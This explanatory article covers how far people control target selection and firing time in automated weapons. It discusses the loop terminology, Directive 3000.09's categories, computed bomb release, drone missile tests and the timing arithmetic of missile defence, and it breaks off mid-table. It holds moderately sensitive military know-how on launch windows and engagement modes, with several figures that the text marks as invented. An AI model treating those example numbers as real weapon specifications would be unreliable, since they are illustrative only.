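# Automated firing time and human judgement: supervising a weapon within approved limits, or deciding each lethal engagement

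## The terms, and the steps between detecting a target and firing

Automation in weapons means a machine carries out some of the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Armed forces have used it since the Second World War, when the German navy fired a torpedo called the Zaunkönig, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences that can select and fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person supervises.

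In many aircraft and missile-defence systems, a person approves a target and sets limits, and a computer then chooses when to fire. Some defensive systems also have a mode in which the computer chooses the target, while a person watches and can stop it. Some critics think neither arrangement is enough and want per-decision judgement, meaning that a person assesses and approves each engagement before the weapon fires. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, or one group of targets, from the decision to fire until the weapon takes effect.

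### From detection to assessment

Sources list the steps differently. Scharre and Horowitz include acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, cueing them (pointing them out to an operator), selecting and prioritising them, timing the shot, homing and detonation. The US Navy, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, as performing its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". For a missile fired at an aircraft, a workable order is to detect, track, identify and select the target, authorise the shot, time it, guide the missile and assess the result.

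Machines do almost all of the detection and tracking. A radar picks up an echo, and a computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and heading. An operator can point the radar elsewhere or discard a track that looks like a flock of birds, but nobody plots tracks by hand when there are only seconds to respond.

The person has more to do during identification. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot fighting beyond visual range, who cannot see the other aircraft either directly or in an image. A computer supplies an identity, typically from radar. The pilot weighs that against altitude, airspeed, the general situation and the reply, if any, to an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The pilot can reject the computer's label, but most of the evidence for doing so also comes through instruments.

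Selection means choosing a particular target to attack, and authorisation means permitting the use of force against it. A fighter pilot usually does both at once. In Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence, they are separate steps. According to Human Rights Watch, the system detects a rocket and sends an operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire.

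A person or a computer then chooses the moment to fire. A person can control the timing by withholding permission until that moment. Alternatively, the person can give permission early and let a computer choose the moment, which is common when the shot needs more precision than a human hand can give. The person can still intervene by withdrawing permission, if the system allows it and there is time.

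How much control a person has over a weapon in flight depends on the model. Operators can redirect the Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target by radio link. "Fire and forget" weapons have no such link, so nobody can recall them. Some of these lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) and home in on whatever matches their parameters. The pilot then relies on firing in a direction and at a time that will put only the intended aircraft in the seeker's view. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a cruise missile can fly for several hours, so the person who fired it may know rather little about the target at the moment of impact.

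The last step is assessment, in which a person or a computer judges whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. If the original permission covered several shots, the system may fire the next missile without a new decision by a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers describe the person's place in this sequence with the image of a loop. Scharre and Horowitz define the terms by who chooses the target:

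- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that a person has decided to engage.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets itself, and a person can monitor it and stop it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets itself, and nobody can monitor it and step in.

The Israeli Harpy is the usual example of a weapon with people out of the loop. It circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives into a match. Its manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Harpy doesn't need machine learning to work this way. How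 much people hand over to a weapon is separate from how sophisticated it is. Even a landmine, which has a very simple trigger, leaves people out of the loop once it is armed.

Human Rights Watch uses the same three phrases a little differently. It defines human-in-the-loop weapons as those that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A weapon that times its own shots fits this definition if the earlier approval of the target counts as the command, but not if the command has to come at the moment of firing. Human Rights Watch also classes a supervised weapon as "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively absent.

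Some specialists would drop the image of a loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy, objects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the image implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, accepts that the image helped with simpler, linear systems but thinks it is no longer useful now that systems are more complex.

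The complaint has some force, because "the loop" is ambiguous unless one names the step. If the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval for its target will not fire, but one whose target has already been approved and that controls its own timing will. In the second case, the person is in the loop for selection and, at most, on the loop for timing.

Naming the automated step is therefore more useful. *Automated timing* means that a person has looked at the available evidence about a particular target, such as an aircraft, and decided that it should be attacked, and the system chooses only when to fire. *Automated selection* means that the system chooses both the target and the time. People set the criteria for what should be attacked beforehand, and sensors and software determine whether a given aircraft meets them.

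Both arrangements depend on an *envelope*, the limits within which the system may fire, such as the kinds of target, the area, the time, the flight conditions and the number of shots. Designers can build an envelope into the hardware. For example, a homing missile with a narrow field of view and a short flight cannot search widely for other targets. Operators can also set an envelope in software for a particular day and place. A tight envelope limits the damage from a mistake, but if the machine still chooses targets within it, selection is automated, not just timing.

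### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The United States draws its main legal and administrative line at target selection. The current definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

Once someone has switched it on, an *autonomous weapon system* can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition expressly includes the *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, which selects and engages targets itself but lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

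A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Under the department's definition, such a system may automate the "timing of when to fire" and remain semi-autonomous, but only if the operator keeps control over the selection of individual targets and specific target groups. On the same condition, it may also automate acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritising selected targets, and guiding the weapon in its final approach.

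The department's policy classes supervised systems as a type of autonomous system, but summaries sometimes treat the two as separate categories. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous systems, "human on the loop" to supervised ones and "human out of the loop" to autonomous ones. The primer also applies the department's definition to *lethal autonomous weapon systems* (LAWS), the term in UN talks for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The department's term omits "lethal", and the Directive covers non-lethal force as well.

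The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It never uses the words "human in the loop", an omission that Horowitz describes as intentional.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on what its users intend it to do, so the same machine can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published after a White House order to update the Directive, cites the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly operate as a semi-autonomous one.

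An operator can approve several targets at once if they form a "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The definition excludes general classes of target and also specific types, such as a particular model of tank or aircraft. For example, four fighters approaching from the north are a specific target group. A weapon that searches for any fighter of a certain model is selecting its own targets, because a model is a type rather than a discrete group.

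The definition is less clear in borderline cases than in the examples. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation which a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether each tank in the area is still part of the group the commander approved, because the definition does not specify how long a group lasts, how far apart its members may move, or how the weapon should tell a member from a similar tank that was never in the formation. These gaps matter more as the delay between approval and firing grows, and automated timing always involves some delay.

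### Two aircraft, three arrangements

Suppose that a warship's radar shows two crewed aircraft, A and B, flying towards the ship. An officer has authority to shoot them down. The ship could handle them in any of these ways:

| Step | Officer approves each shot | Officer names both aircraft | Officer sets criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Computer proposes, officer checks | Computer proposes, officer checks | Computer |
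| Select | Officer, one aircraft at a time | Officer, A and B together | Computer |
| Authorise | Officer, for each missile | Officer, once for the group | Officer, by switching the mode on |
| Time the shot | Officer | Computer | Computer |
| Guide | Missile | Missile | Missile |
| Assess and fire again | Officer | Computer, up to the permitted number | Computer, while the mode is on |

When the officer approves each shot, they give one command to fire a missile at A and a separate command to fire another at B. Each decision uses some of the time the ship has left.

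When the officer names both aircraft, the permission might allow the computer to fire up to four missiles at A and B within the next three minutes, while they remain inside a marked area. The computer fires when it calculates that a missile has a good chance of an intercept, perhaps forty seconds after the officer gives permission.

When the officer sets criteria for firing, these might cover any aircraft inside a marked sector that is closing on the ship above a certain speed and has given no friendly reply. A and B both fit, so the computer fires at both. The officer watches and can halt the system but does not choose either aircraft as a target. The Phalanx has a mode of this kind. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a human can track and engage. Horowitz finds human judgement even in automatic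 mode, in the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use and the operator's decision to turn the mode on.

The same missiles may hit the same aircraft in all three cases. But under the Directive, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous when the officer approves each shot or names both aircraft, and as operator-supervised autonomous when the officer only sets criteria.

The difference matters in practice when the situation changes. Suppose B turns for home but stays inside the marked area. An officer who approves each shot can see the turn and hold fire. If the officer has already named both aircraft, the computer will fire at B unless the officer withdraws permission or someone has made "still approaching" a condition. The criteria-based system will not fire at B, because B no longer meets the criteria.

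Suppose an airliner with a failed transponder (the radio that answers identification signals) flies into the sector, heading for the ship. It was not on the officer's list, so a system with automated timing should not fire at it unless the computer confuses its track with A's or B's. The criteria-based system will fire at it if it is fast enough and nobody intervenes. The Department of Defense calls such an attack an *unintended engagement*, which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

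### The law that applies to the shot

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in all of these arrangements, and three of its rules matter most. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

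The duty to cancel an attack matters for automated timing because facts can change between the officer's approval and the moment the computer fires. When the system selects targets automatically, people have to do much of the verification before they know which aircraft will appear, while writing the criteria and deciding where and when to switch the system on. US policy assigns that work to people. The Congressional Research Service lists the required human decisions, which include determining that the weapon's use will comply with the law of war.

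## How aircraft systems choose the moment of release

Aircraft timed their own bomb releases before they carried digital computers. On American bombers of the Second World War, the bombardier kept the crosshairs of the Norden bombsight on a target, and the sight, a mechanical computer, released the bombs when the aircraft reached the right point. In fighters today, software times the release, and a person still chooses the target.

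### Computed release and the held button

Pilots can also time the drop themselves, in a mode called *continuously computed impact point* (CCIP). According to Navy Flight Manuals' *Continuously Computed Impact Point (CCIP)*, a cross with a "pipper" on the display marks where the weapon would hit if the pilot released it immediately. The computer corrects the mark for dive angle, airspeed, altitude and wind. The pilot flies until the pipper lies over the target and then presses the release button.

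In the *continuously computed release point* (CCRP) mode, the computer does the timing. Details vary between aircraft, but the usual sequence is:

1. The pilot designates a target by placing a marker on it with the radar, a camera pod or the head-up display, or by calling up stored coordinates.
2. The computer works out where a bomb released now would land, and displays a steering line. The pilot follows the line so that the bomb will not fall to the left or right.
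3. The pilot presses the release button and holds it down. Nothing drops yet. The pressure on the button is the pilot's consent.
4. The computer releases the bomb when the predicted impact point meets the target.

If the pilot lets go of the button before the fourth step, the bomb stays on the aircraft. If the pilot has set up a string of bombs, letting go partway through generally keeps the rest on board. The button has no effect on a bomb that has already left the aircraft.

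A pilot withdraws held consent by relaxing a thumb, whereas the timed permission in the warship example remains in force if the officer's order to stop does not get through. Railways use the same principle as held consent in the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver collapses.

But the consent covers only the point that the pilot designated, and the computer doesn't check what is there. If the pilot has marked the wrong building, holding the button confirms the mistake. The judgement the button adds therefore depends on what the pilot can see while pressing it. A pilot with a camera pod trained on the target can notice a bus pulling up and let go, but one relying on stored coordinates above solid cloud knows no more at release than when designating the target.

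### What a fifth of a second does

Suppose an aircraft flies level at 200 m/s, 3,000 m above its target. Ignoring air resistance, the bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed while it falls. The fall time *t* comes from *h* = ½*gt*², where *h* is the height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(2 × 3,000 / 9.81) ≈ 24.7 s

The bomb travels about 4,950 m forward as it falls, so the aircraft has to release it that far short of the target. If an aircraft flying at 200 m/s releases the bomb 0.2 s late, the bomb lands 40 m past the target, enough to miss a bridge.

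People take about 0.2 s to react to even a simple visual signal. A practised pilot can anticipate the moment of release, but can hardly do so to within a few hundredths of a second every time while also flying the aircraft. The pilot may also be unable to see the target, because at the release point it lies about 31 degrees below the horizon, which is under the nose in most fighters. CCIP therefore suits diving attacks, in which the pilot can see the target over the nose and the bomb falls for less time. Computed release also works in level flight, above cloud and in a climb.

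The calculation changes quickly when the aircraft manoeuvres. If the same aircraft is climbing at 50 m/s when it releases the bomb, with the same forward speed, the bomb rises before it falls:

*t* = (50 + √(50² + 2*gh*)) / *g* ≈ 30.3 s

The release point is then about 6,070 m from the target, more than a kilometre further than in level flight, and a pilot could not judge it by eye while pulling the nose up.

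Automating the timing removes only the timing error. In the level case, an error of 2 m/s in the measured ground speed moves the impact by 49 m, and an error of 30 m in the height above the target moves it by about 25 m. The computer also has to estimate drag and changing winds. It can release the bomb at exactly the instant it calculated and still miss by more than a late manual release would have caused.

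The bomb then falls for nearly 25 seconds, and nobody can recall it. A truck driving at 15 m/s covers 370 m in that time. The pilot may have held the button for only a few seconds, so most of the time in which the situation can change comes after the computer releases the bomb. The fall would take just as long if the pilot had timed the drop by hand. Taking the timing away from the computer would therefore make an unguided bomb less accurate and give the pilot very little extra opportunity to cancel.

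### Automated gunnery on the F-15

To aim a gun, the pilot has to point the whole aircraft. At a range of 945 m, an aiming error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, puts the shells almost a metre off. The shells take roughly a second to arrive, and in that time a target turning at 2.7 g moves about 13 m off its original straight path.

Around 1980 the US Air Force tried to improve on this by connecting the fire-control computer to the flight controls, an arrangement called *integrated flight and fire control* (IFFC). Cost was part of the appeal. According to Air Power Australia (1982), accuracy had improved over three decades mostly because designers put guidance into the weapons. They had paid little attention to delivering cheap bombs and cannon shells precisely, and missile stocks were running low.

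The test aircraft was an F-15B, a two-seat fighter that McDonnell Aircraft Company had modified. *THE ANATOMY OF A TECHNOLOGY TEST BED* (Marti, Woods and Swartz, 1981) describes how it was selected and converted. According to Retiree News' *Check Six* (2018), the aircraft's controls accepted inputs from both the pilot and the automatic system, and the aircraft responded to them differently depending on how it was delivering a weapon. General Electric ran a parallel project called Firefly III. A pod with a laser and a television camera tracked the target. The pilot brought the nose roughly into line, and while the tracker held its lock, the system added the small corrections that pilots find hardest to make.

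Australian Aviation's *Integrated Flight and Fire Control* (1982) reported one attack on a towed target at 945 m, at 2.7 g and an angle of 30 degrees. The aircraft fired 110 rounds of 20 mm ammunition in 1.1 seconds and scored 18 hits, or 16%. The magazine judged this "enough to put any fighter out of action". It probably was, but a towed target doesn't take evasive action, and the figure would be more informative alongside an unaided pilot's score from the same position.

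Australian Aviation called the run a "coupled automatic attack". "Coupled" means that the computer helped to steer, but not necessarily that it chose when to start the burst. A gun could work like computed release, with the pilot holding the trigger as consent and the computer firing when the predicted path of the shells crosses the target. Or the pilot could fire by hand once the automatic steering had settled. The pilot chooses the target in both arrangements. Because the term fits either one, the F-15 trials are good evidence that automation can aim a gun while a pilot remains at the controls, but weaker evidence about automated timing.

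The Air Force later took the idea further on a modified F-16, in a test phase called the Automated Maneuvering Attack System.

### Launch zones for guided weapons

A guided weapon can correct for a release that is slightly early or late, but it needs enough energy to reach the target and must be able to find it on arrival. The aircraft's computer uses these requirements to calculate a *launch zone*, the set of positions from which a shot should work, and updates it continuously as the aircraft moves.

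The moment to release a guided bomb depends mainly on the aircraft's height, speed and direction, the wind, and the target's position. The crew may also want the bomb to arrive from a particular side, or steeply, for instance to get through a roof. Some systems therefore show a large zone from which the bomb can reach the target, and inside it a smaller one from which it can also arrive at the required angle. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s has five seconds to release the bomb for each kilometre of the zone along its path.

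Air-to-air missiles need more inputs because the target moves. The computer uses the height, speed and heading of both aircraft, the angle between the fighter's nose and the target, and stored data on the missile's performance, which engineers check against simulations and test firings. The display shows several ranges. *Maximum range* is the furthest distance at which the missile can reach a target that keeps the same course and speed. *No-escape range* is the distance within which the missile can still catch the target if it turns round and flees at the moment of launch. *Minimum range* is the distance below which the missile has no time to arm itself and turn.

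The distance from which a pilot can fire depends on what the target does after launch, which the computer can't know. As a rough example, an imaginary missile that averages 900 m/s for 60 seconds covers 54 km. A target flying towards it at 250 m/s covers 15 km in the same time, so the pilot can fire from 54 + 15 = 69 km away. If the target turns and flies away at the same speed, the pilot has to fire from within 54 − 15 = 39 km, ignoring the time the turn takes. Real missiles slow down after their motors burn out, which complicates the calculation but doesn't remove the gap.

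Many fighters display a *shoot cue*, a word or symbol that appears when the target is inside the launch zone. Some change the cue, for example by making it flash, once the target is within no-escape range. For air-to-air missiles, the cue is usually advice. A pilot can fire from too far away, perhaps to make an enemy turn back, or wait after the cue appears. For guided bombs, the software in some aircraft and modes blocks release outside the zone, though the crew may have a manual mode that overrides the block. Blocking release prevents wasted shots but doesn't fire the weapon. Timing becomes automated when the pilot has consented in advance and the system is allowed to release the weapon on entering the zone.

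The zone shows only whether the weapon can reach the target. An airliner flying straight and level will trigger a shoot cue as readily as a fighter, and the cue will probably be steadier. "No-escape" likewise refers to speed and distance, so a target within that range may still survive if it jams the missile's seeker or the fuse fails.

Launch zones also weaken the accuracy argument for automated timing. Suppose that the fighter in the missile example is also flying at 250 m/s, so that the two aircraft close at 500 m/s. The distance between them takes 60 seconds to shrink from 69 km to 39 km. A pilot deciding when to fire within that minute doesn't need a computer's precision, because half a second's hesitation makes almost no difference. Anyone who wants to automate the timing of a guided missile needs other reasons, such as a pilot with too much to do, several targets at once, or a drone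 that may lose contact with its operator.

### Weapon shots by uncrewed aircraft

Four types of uncrewed jet fired air-to-air missiles in tests between November 2025 and November 2026. Three of them, one Australian and two American, are *collaborative combat aircraft* (CCA), which are designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fourth is Turkish.

The division of work is clearest in the Australian test of Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone at the Woomera range in December 2025. Airforce Technology reported that an operator on an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took control of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified the target and shared the data with the other aircraft. The operator then authorised the shot, and the MQ-28 launched an AIM-120 radar-guided missile. The missile destroyed a Phoenix Jet target drone, according to the Australian Department of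 Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025).

Boeing (2025) called this an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the US definitions, it would count as semi-autonomous if the operator had selected that particular target, as the sequence suggests. The MQ-28 carried out the launch, but the sequence doesn't show whether it fired as soon as it had permission or waited for a better position, and only waiting would be a meaningful form of automated timing.

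The first American shot came in July 2026, from Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The missile was again an AIM-120, but the target existed only as data. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive on the sequence. According to the executive, the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. A person therefore gave consent for a particular track. The executive did not say where the track came from or who had judged it hostile, details that hardly matter for a simulated target but would matter a great deal in combat.

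In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, then says the tests show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the operator decides that the drone should fire at a target and the drone then handles the remaining steps, possibly including the timing, which would be supervision within approved limits. How much the operator decides depends on the parameters. An operator who specifies "this track, in the next ten seconds" has come close to deciding the shot itself. If the parameters are "anything hostile in this sector", the drone is selecting targets, and the service's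 first statement would be hard to defend.

Reports differ on whether the Fury's missile was live. D'Urso, in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026), thought it was, because its yellow and brown bands normally mark a warhead and fuel. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The spokesperson is the better authority, and whether the missile was live does not affect who controlled the shot.

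General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance followed in November 2026, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at another digital target (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). The Air Force's rule that a human operator decides on release applies to the whole programme, so a person presumably gave consent. The published accounts do not identify that person, or say who chose the target or how much of the timing the aircraft handled. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the data link and whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Both checks should come before any test that relies on consent sent by radio.

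The Turkish test has the least public information about control. The Kızılelma, made by Baykar, hit a jet-powered target drone off Sinop on the Black Sea with a Gökdoğan missile. Janes and Baykar date the test to 29 November 2025, while Trevithick puts it in December. Janes reported that the Kızılelma's own radar detected the target. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* describes the radar as "designating" it, which could mean only that the radar supplied the track. Neither description identifies who selected the target, who gave consent or what determined when the missile was launched. The organisers had launched the target drone for the test, so people had in effect chosen it before the Kızılelma's radar found it, and the missing details do not imply that nobody was in control.

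The two American shots had no physical target, and the organisers supplied the targets for the Australian and Turkish ones. These tests show that an uncrewed aircraft can carry out a shot, but they provide little evidence of how a human supervisor would handle a doubtful track with other aircraft nearby.

In a later MQ-28 test, the operator consented after the aircraft had reached a release position, whereas in computed release the pilot consents first and the computer releases the weapon at the right position. *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew itself to a suitable release position at the Point Mugu range in California while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. An operator at a ground station then authorised the engagement, and the aircraft dropped an apparently inert Small Diameter Bomb,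 which is a guided weapon. Consenting at this later point gives the operator the latest available information, and a guided bomb can tolerate the delay. Boeing has not disclosed the type of target or the exact release conditions.

Consent sent by radio takes longer to reach the weapon than consent given by a button in the cockpit. A command relayed through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, excluding processing, and at 200 m/s the aircraft travels roughly 50 m in that time. An operator could allow for a constant delay, but real delays vary, so a drone that drops unguided bombs would have to time the release on board. The delay is trivial for the guided weapons in these tests.

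A broken link is more serious. A pilot ends consent by releasing the button, but for a drone that loses contact, designers must decide in advance whether the last permission lapses or remains valid until it expires. If it lapses, an enemy can prevent the shot by jamming the radio. If it remains valid, the drone may fire after the operator has changed their mind but can no longer cancel the permission. Designers could copy the held button by letting the drone fire only while it receives a continuous signal from the ground station, which would be safer but easier to jam.

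The US Air Force will soon have to settle such details for a large fleet. It wants more than 150 of these aircraft before the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop, and Rogoway reports a goal of at least 500 by 2032. Both American types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. The service has promised only "limited details" about the exercise.

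## How missile-defence systems choose the moment of launch

Missile defenders have good reason to let a computer time the launch, because they may have only seconds to act and dozens of targets may arrive together. The crew of a ship under attack can't try again if they miss the moment to fire, whereas a pilot who misses the moment to drop a bomb can often fly round for another attempt. Accuracy alone is a weaker reason, because a guided missile can correct its own course.

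### From the first echo to kill assessment

The radar first has to detect a target. The radar for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, has three search modes, according to a US Army handbook hosted by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. In a fence search, the radar sweeps a narrow band of sky and detects whatever crosses it. A volume search covers a whole block of sky, and a cued search looks where another sensor has detected something.

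The computer then needs several echoes to form a track. Suppose a radar measures position to within about 50 m and gets one echo per second. Two successive echoes give the target's speed with a typical error of 70 m/s, which is too large to predict where an interceptor should meet it. Two echoes five seconds apart cut the error to about 14 m/s, and an operator can't shorten that wait by reacting faster.

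To classify the track, the computer compares its speed, height and path with those of known kinds of target, such as aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. It also checks for evidence of who operates the target. The Ship Self-Defense System on some American ships combines detections from several radars with "identification friend or foe" replies and any radio or radar signals the target gives off, according to the U.S. Navy manual page *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

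How often the computer misclassifies an object depends heavily on what else is in the sky. Hawley (2017) makes this point in *Patriot Wars* about Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a US system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and a computer is more likely to mistake one thing for another.

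Next, the computer ranks the threats by urgency, which depends on speed as well as distance. A missile 20 km away travelling at 900 m/s arrives in 22 seconds, sooner than one 10 km away travelling at 300 m/s, which takes 33. The ranking can also depend on where each missile is heading and what it would hit.

Weapon assignment matches interceptors to threats. Suppose launcher 1 can reach missiles X and Y, but launcher 2 can reach only X. A crew that uses launcher 1 against X has nothing left for Y. A computer can compare all the pairings in a fraction of a second. An operator who approves one shot at a time may unknowingly spoil the plan, because rejecting one pairing changes which others make sense.

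The interceptor has to be launched within a window. The window opens once an interceptor could reach the threat, and closes at the *latest launch time*, the last moment when a launch could still intercept the threat far enough away. Firing early leaves time for a second attempt if the first one misses, but waiting gives the crew longer to identify the target.

To assess a kill, the computer checks whether the target has broken up, slowed down or left its predicted path. This check takes time and can be wrong, because debris can hide a surviving warhead and a damaged missile may still coast into the ship.

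### How long a person has to decide

A short formula gives the latest launch time, counted from the moment of detection:

latest launch time = (R_d − R_k)/v_t − R_k/v_i

Here R_d is the range at which the radar detects the threat, R_k is the nearest acceptable range for the intercept, v_t is the threat's speed and v_i is the interceptor's speed. The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from R_d to R_k, and the second is the time the interceptor takes to reach R_k. The formula assumes that the threat flies straight at the launcher and that both speeds stay constant, so it only roughly approximates a real engagement.

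In an example with invented figures, a radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the crew wants to destroy it at least 5 km away. The interceptor flies at 1,000 m/s, and the computer takes 6 seconds to form and classify a track.

If the missile flies at 300 m/s, the latest launch time is 20,000/300 − 5,000/1,000 ≈ 61.7 s. Subtracting the 6 seconds leaves an operator about 56 seconds to decide. At 900 m/s, the latest launch time falls to 17.2 s and the operator has about 11 seconds, in which they could glance at a display and press a button but could hardly consult anyone.

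Six seconds is a plausible figure. The published response times that Watts and Bode (2021) collected in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* include 4 to 6 seconds for the Russian Pantsir-S1, 5 to 8 for the Tor-M1, 6 for the British Rapier and 9 to 10 for the long-range S-400. The comparison is rough because a quoted response time may extend all the way to launch.

Defenders can gain time most directly by detecting the threat sooner. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 1.1 seconds against the faster missile and 3.3 seconds against the slower one. But a better radar won't always help a ship, because the Earth's curve hides low-flying missiles. A radar 20 m above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 m until it is about 28 km away, though a sensor elsewhere can detect it sooner. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a simulated engagement in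 October 2019 in which the US military tested whether Patriot could launch using data from a THAAD radar.

If the crew plans a single shot, doubling the interceptor's speed to 2,000 m/s adds only 2.5 seconds to the time available before launch, because the flight took just 5 seconds at the slower speed. The benefit is much larger if the crew wants time for a second shot.

### One interceptor at a time, or two together

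A crew can fire one interceptor, check the result and fire another only if the first missed, which air defenders call *shoot-look-shoot*. The crew can also fire two interceptors at the same target at almost the same moment, as a *salvo*.

The choice depends first on how much time is available. Suppose the threat is flying at 900 m/s and checking whether the first interceptor hit it takes 2 seconds. The second interceptor must leave by 17.2 s, so the first has to reach the threat by 15.2 s. The threat is then 11.3 km away, and the interceptor needs 11.3 seconds to get there, so it would have to leave by 3.9 s. But the computer doesn't finish classifying the track until 6 s, so the crew could keep the second chance only by firing before it knew what the target was.

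The same arithmetic gives very different results for slower threats, including a propeller-driven attack drone at around 50 m/s:

| Threat speed | Latest launch | Time to decide after classification | Latest first shot that allows a check and a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 395 s | 389 s | 388 s |
| 300 m/s | 61.7 s | 56 s | 52.6 s |
| 900 m/s | 17.2 s | 11 s | 3.9 s |

Against the fastest missile, the crew can fire a salvo or improve its equipment. With 2,000 m/s interceptors, the first shot can wait until 13.2 s, which gives a person about 7 seconds to decide and still leaves time for a second attempt. With the original interceptors, the radar would need to detect the missile at nearly 27 km just to let the first shot wait for classification. Giving a person ten seconds to decide would increase that distance to about 36 km.

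Shoot-look-shoot, however, uses less ammunition. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success and the chances are independent, two of them destroy the target 91% of the time under either method. A salvo always uses two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot uses 1.3 on average because the crew needs the second one only 30% of the time. With 16 interceptors on board, a crew could engage 8 threats with salvos or about 12 with shoot-look-shoot. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because a decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool an identical one right behind it.

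The two methods also differ in how much chance they give an operator to reconsider. A salvo commits both missiles in one decision. Shoot-look-shoot creates a pause in which an operator who is watching could notice a mistake and stop the second shot. Kill assessment checks whether the target was destroyed, not whether it was correctly identified. If the first missile missed an airliner, the computer would find the airliner still flying and fire again.

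### The modes of Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome

All four systems automate much of the sequence, but they stop for a person at different points. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx can each select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing every shot. Outsiders can be more confident about the details of some systems than others. Watts and Bode, whose catalogue covers 28 air defences, warn that many capabilities are secret, some of the public information is vague or contradictory, and the rules under which crews use the systems are uncertain. In the table, "inferred" marks entries that go beyond what the public descriptions state.

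| System and mode | Who selects the target | Who times the shot | How a person holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, with doctrine set to engage | Computer, using conditions that operators entered | Computer (inferred) | Changes or switches off the doctrine (inferred) |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Operator, with the computer's help | Computer, once authorised (inferred) | Withholds authorisation |
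| Patriot, automatic | Computer | Computer | Halts the engagement, or keeps the launchers on standby |
| Phalanx, manual | Operator | Operator | Doesn't give the order to fire |
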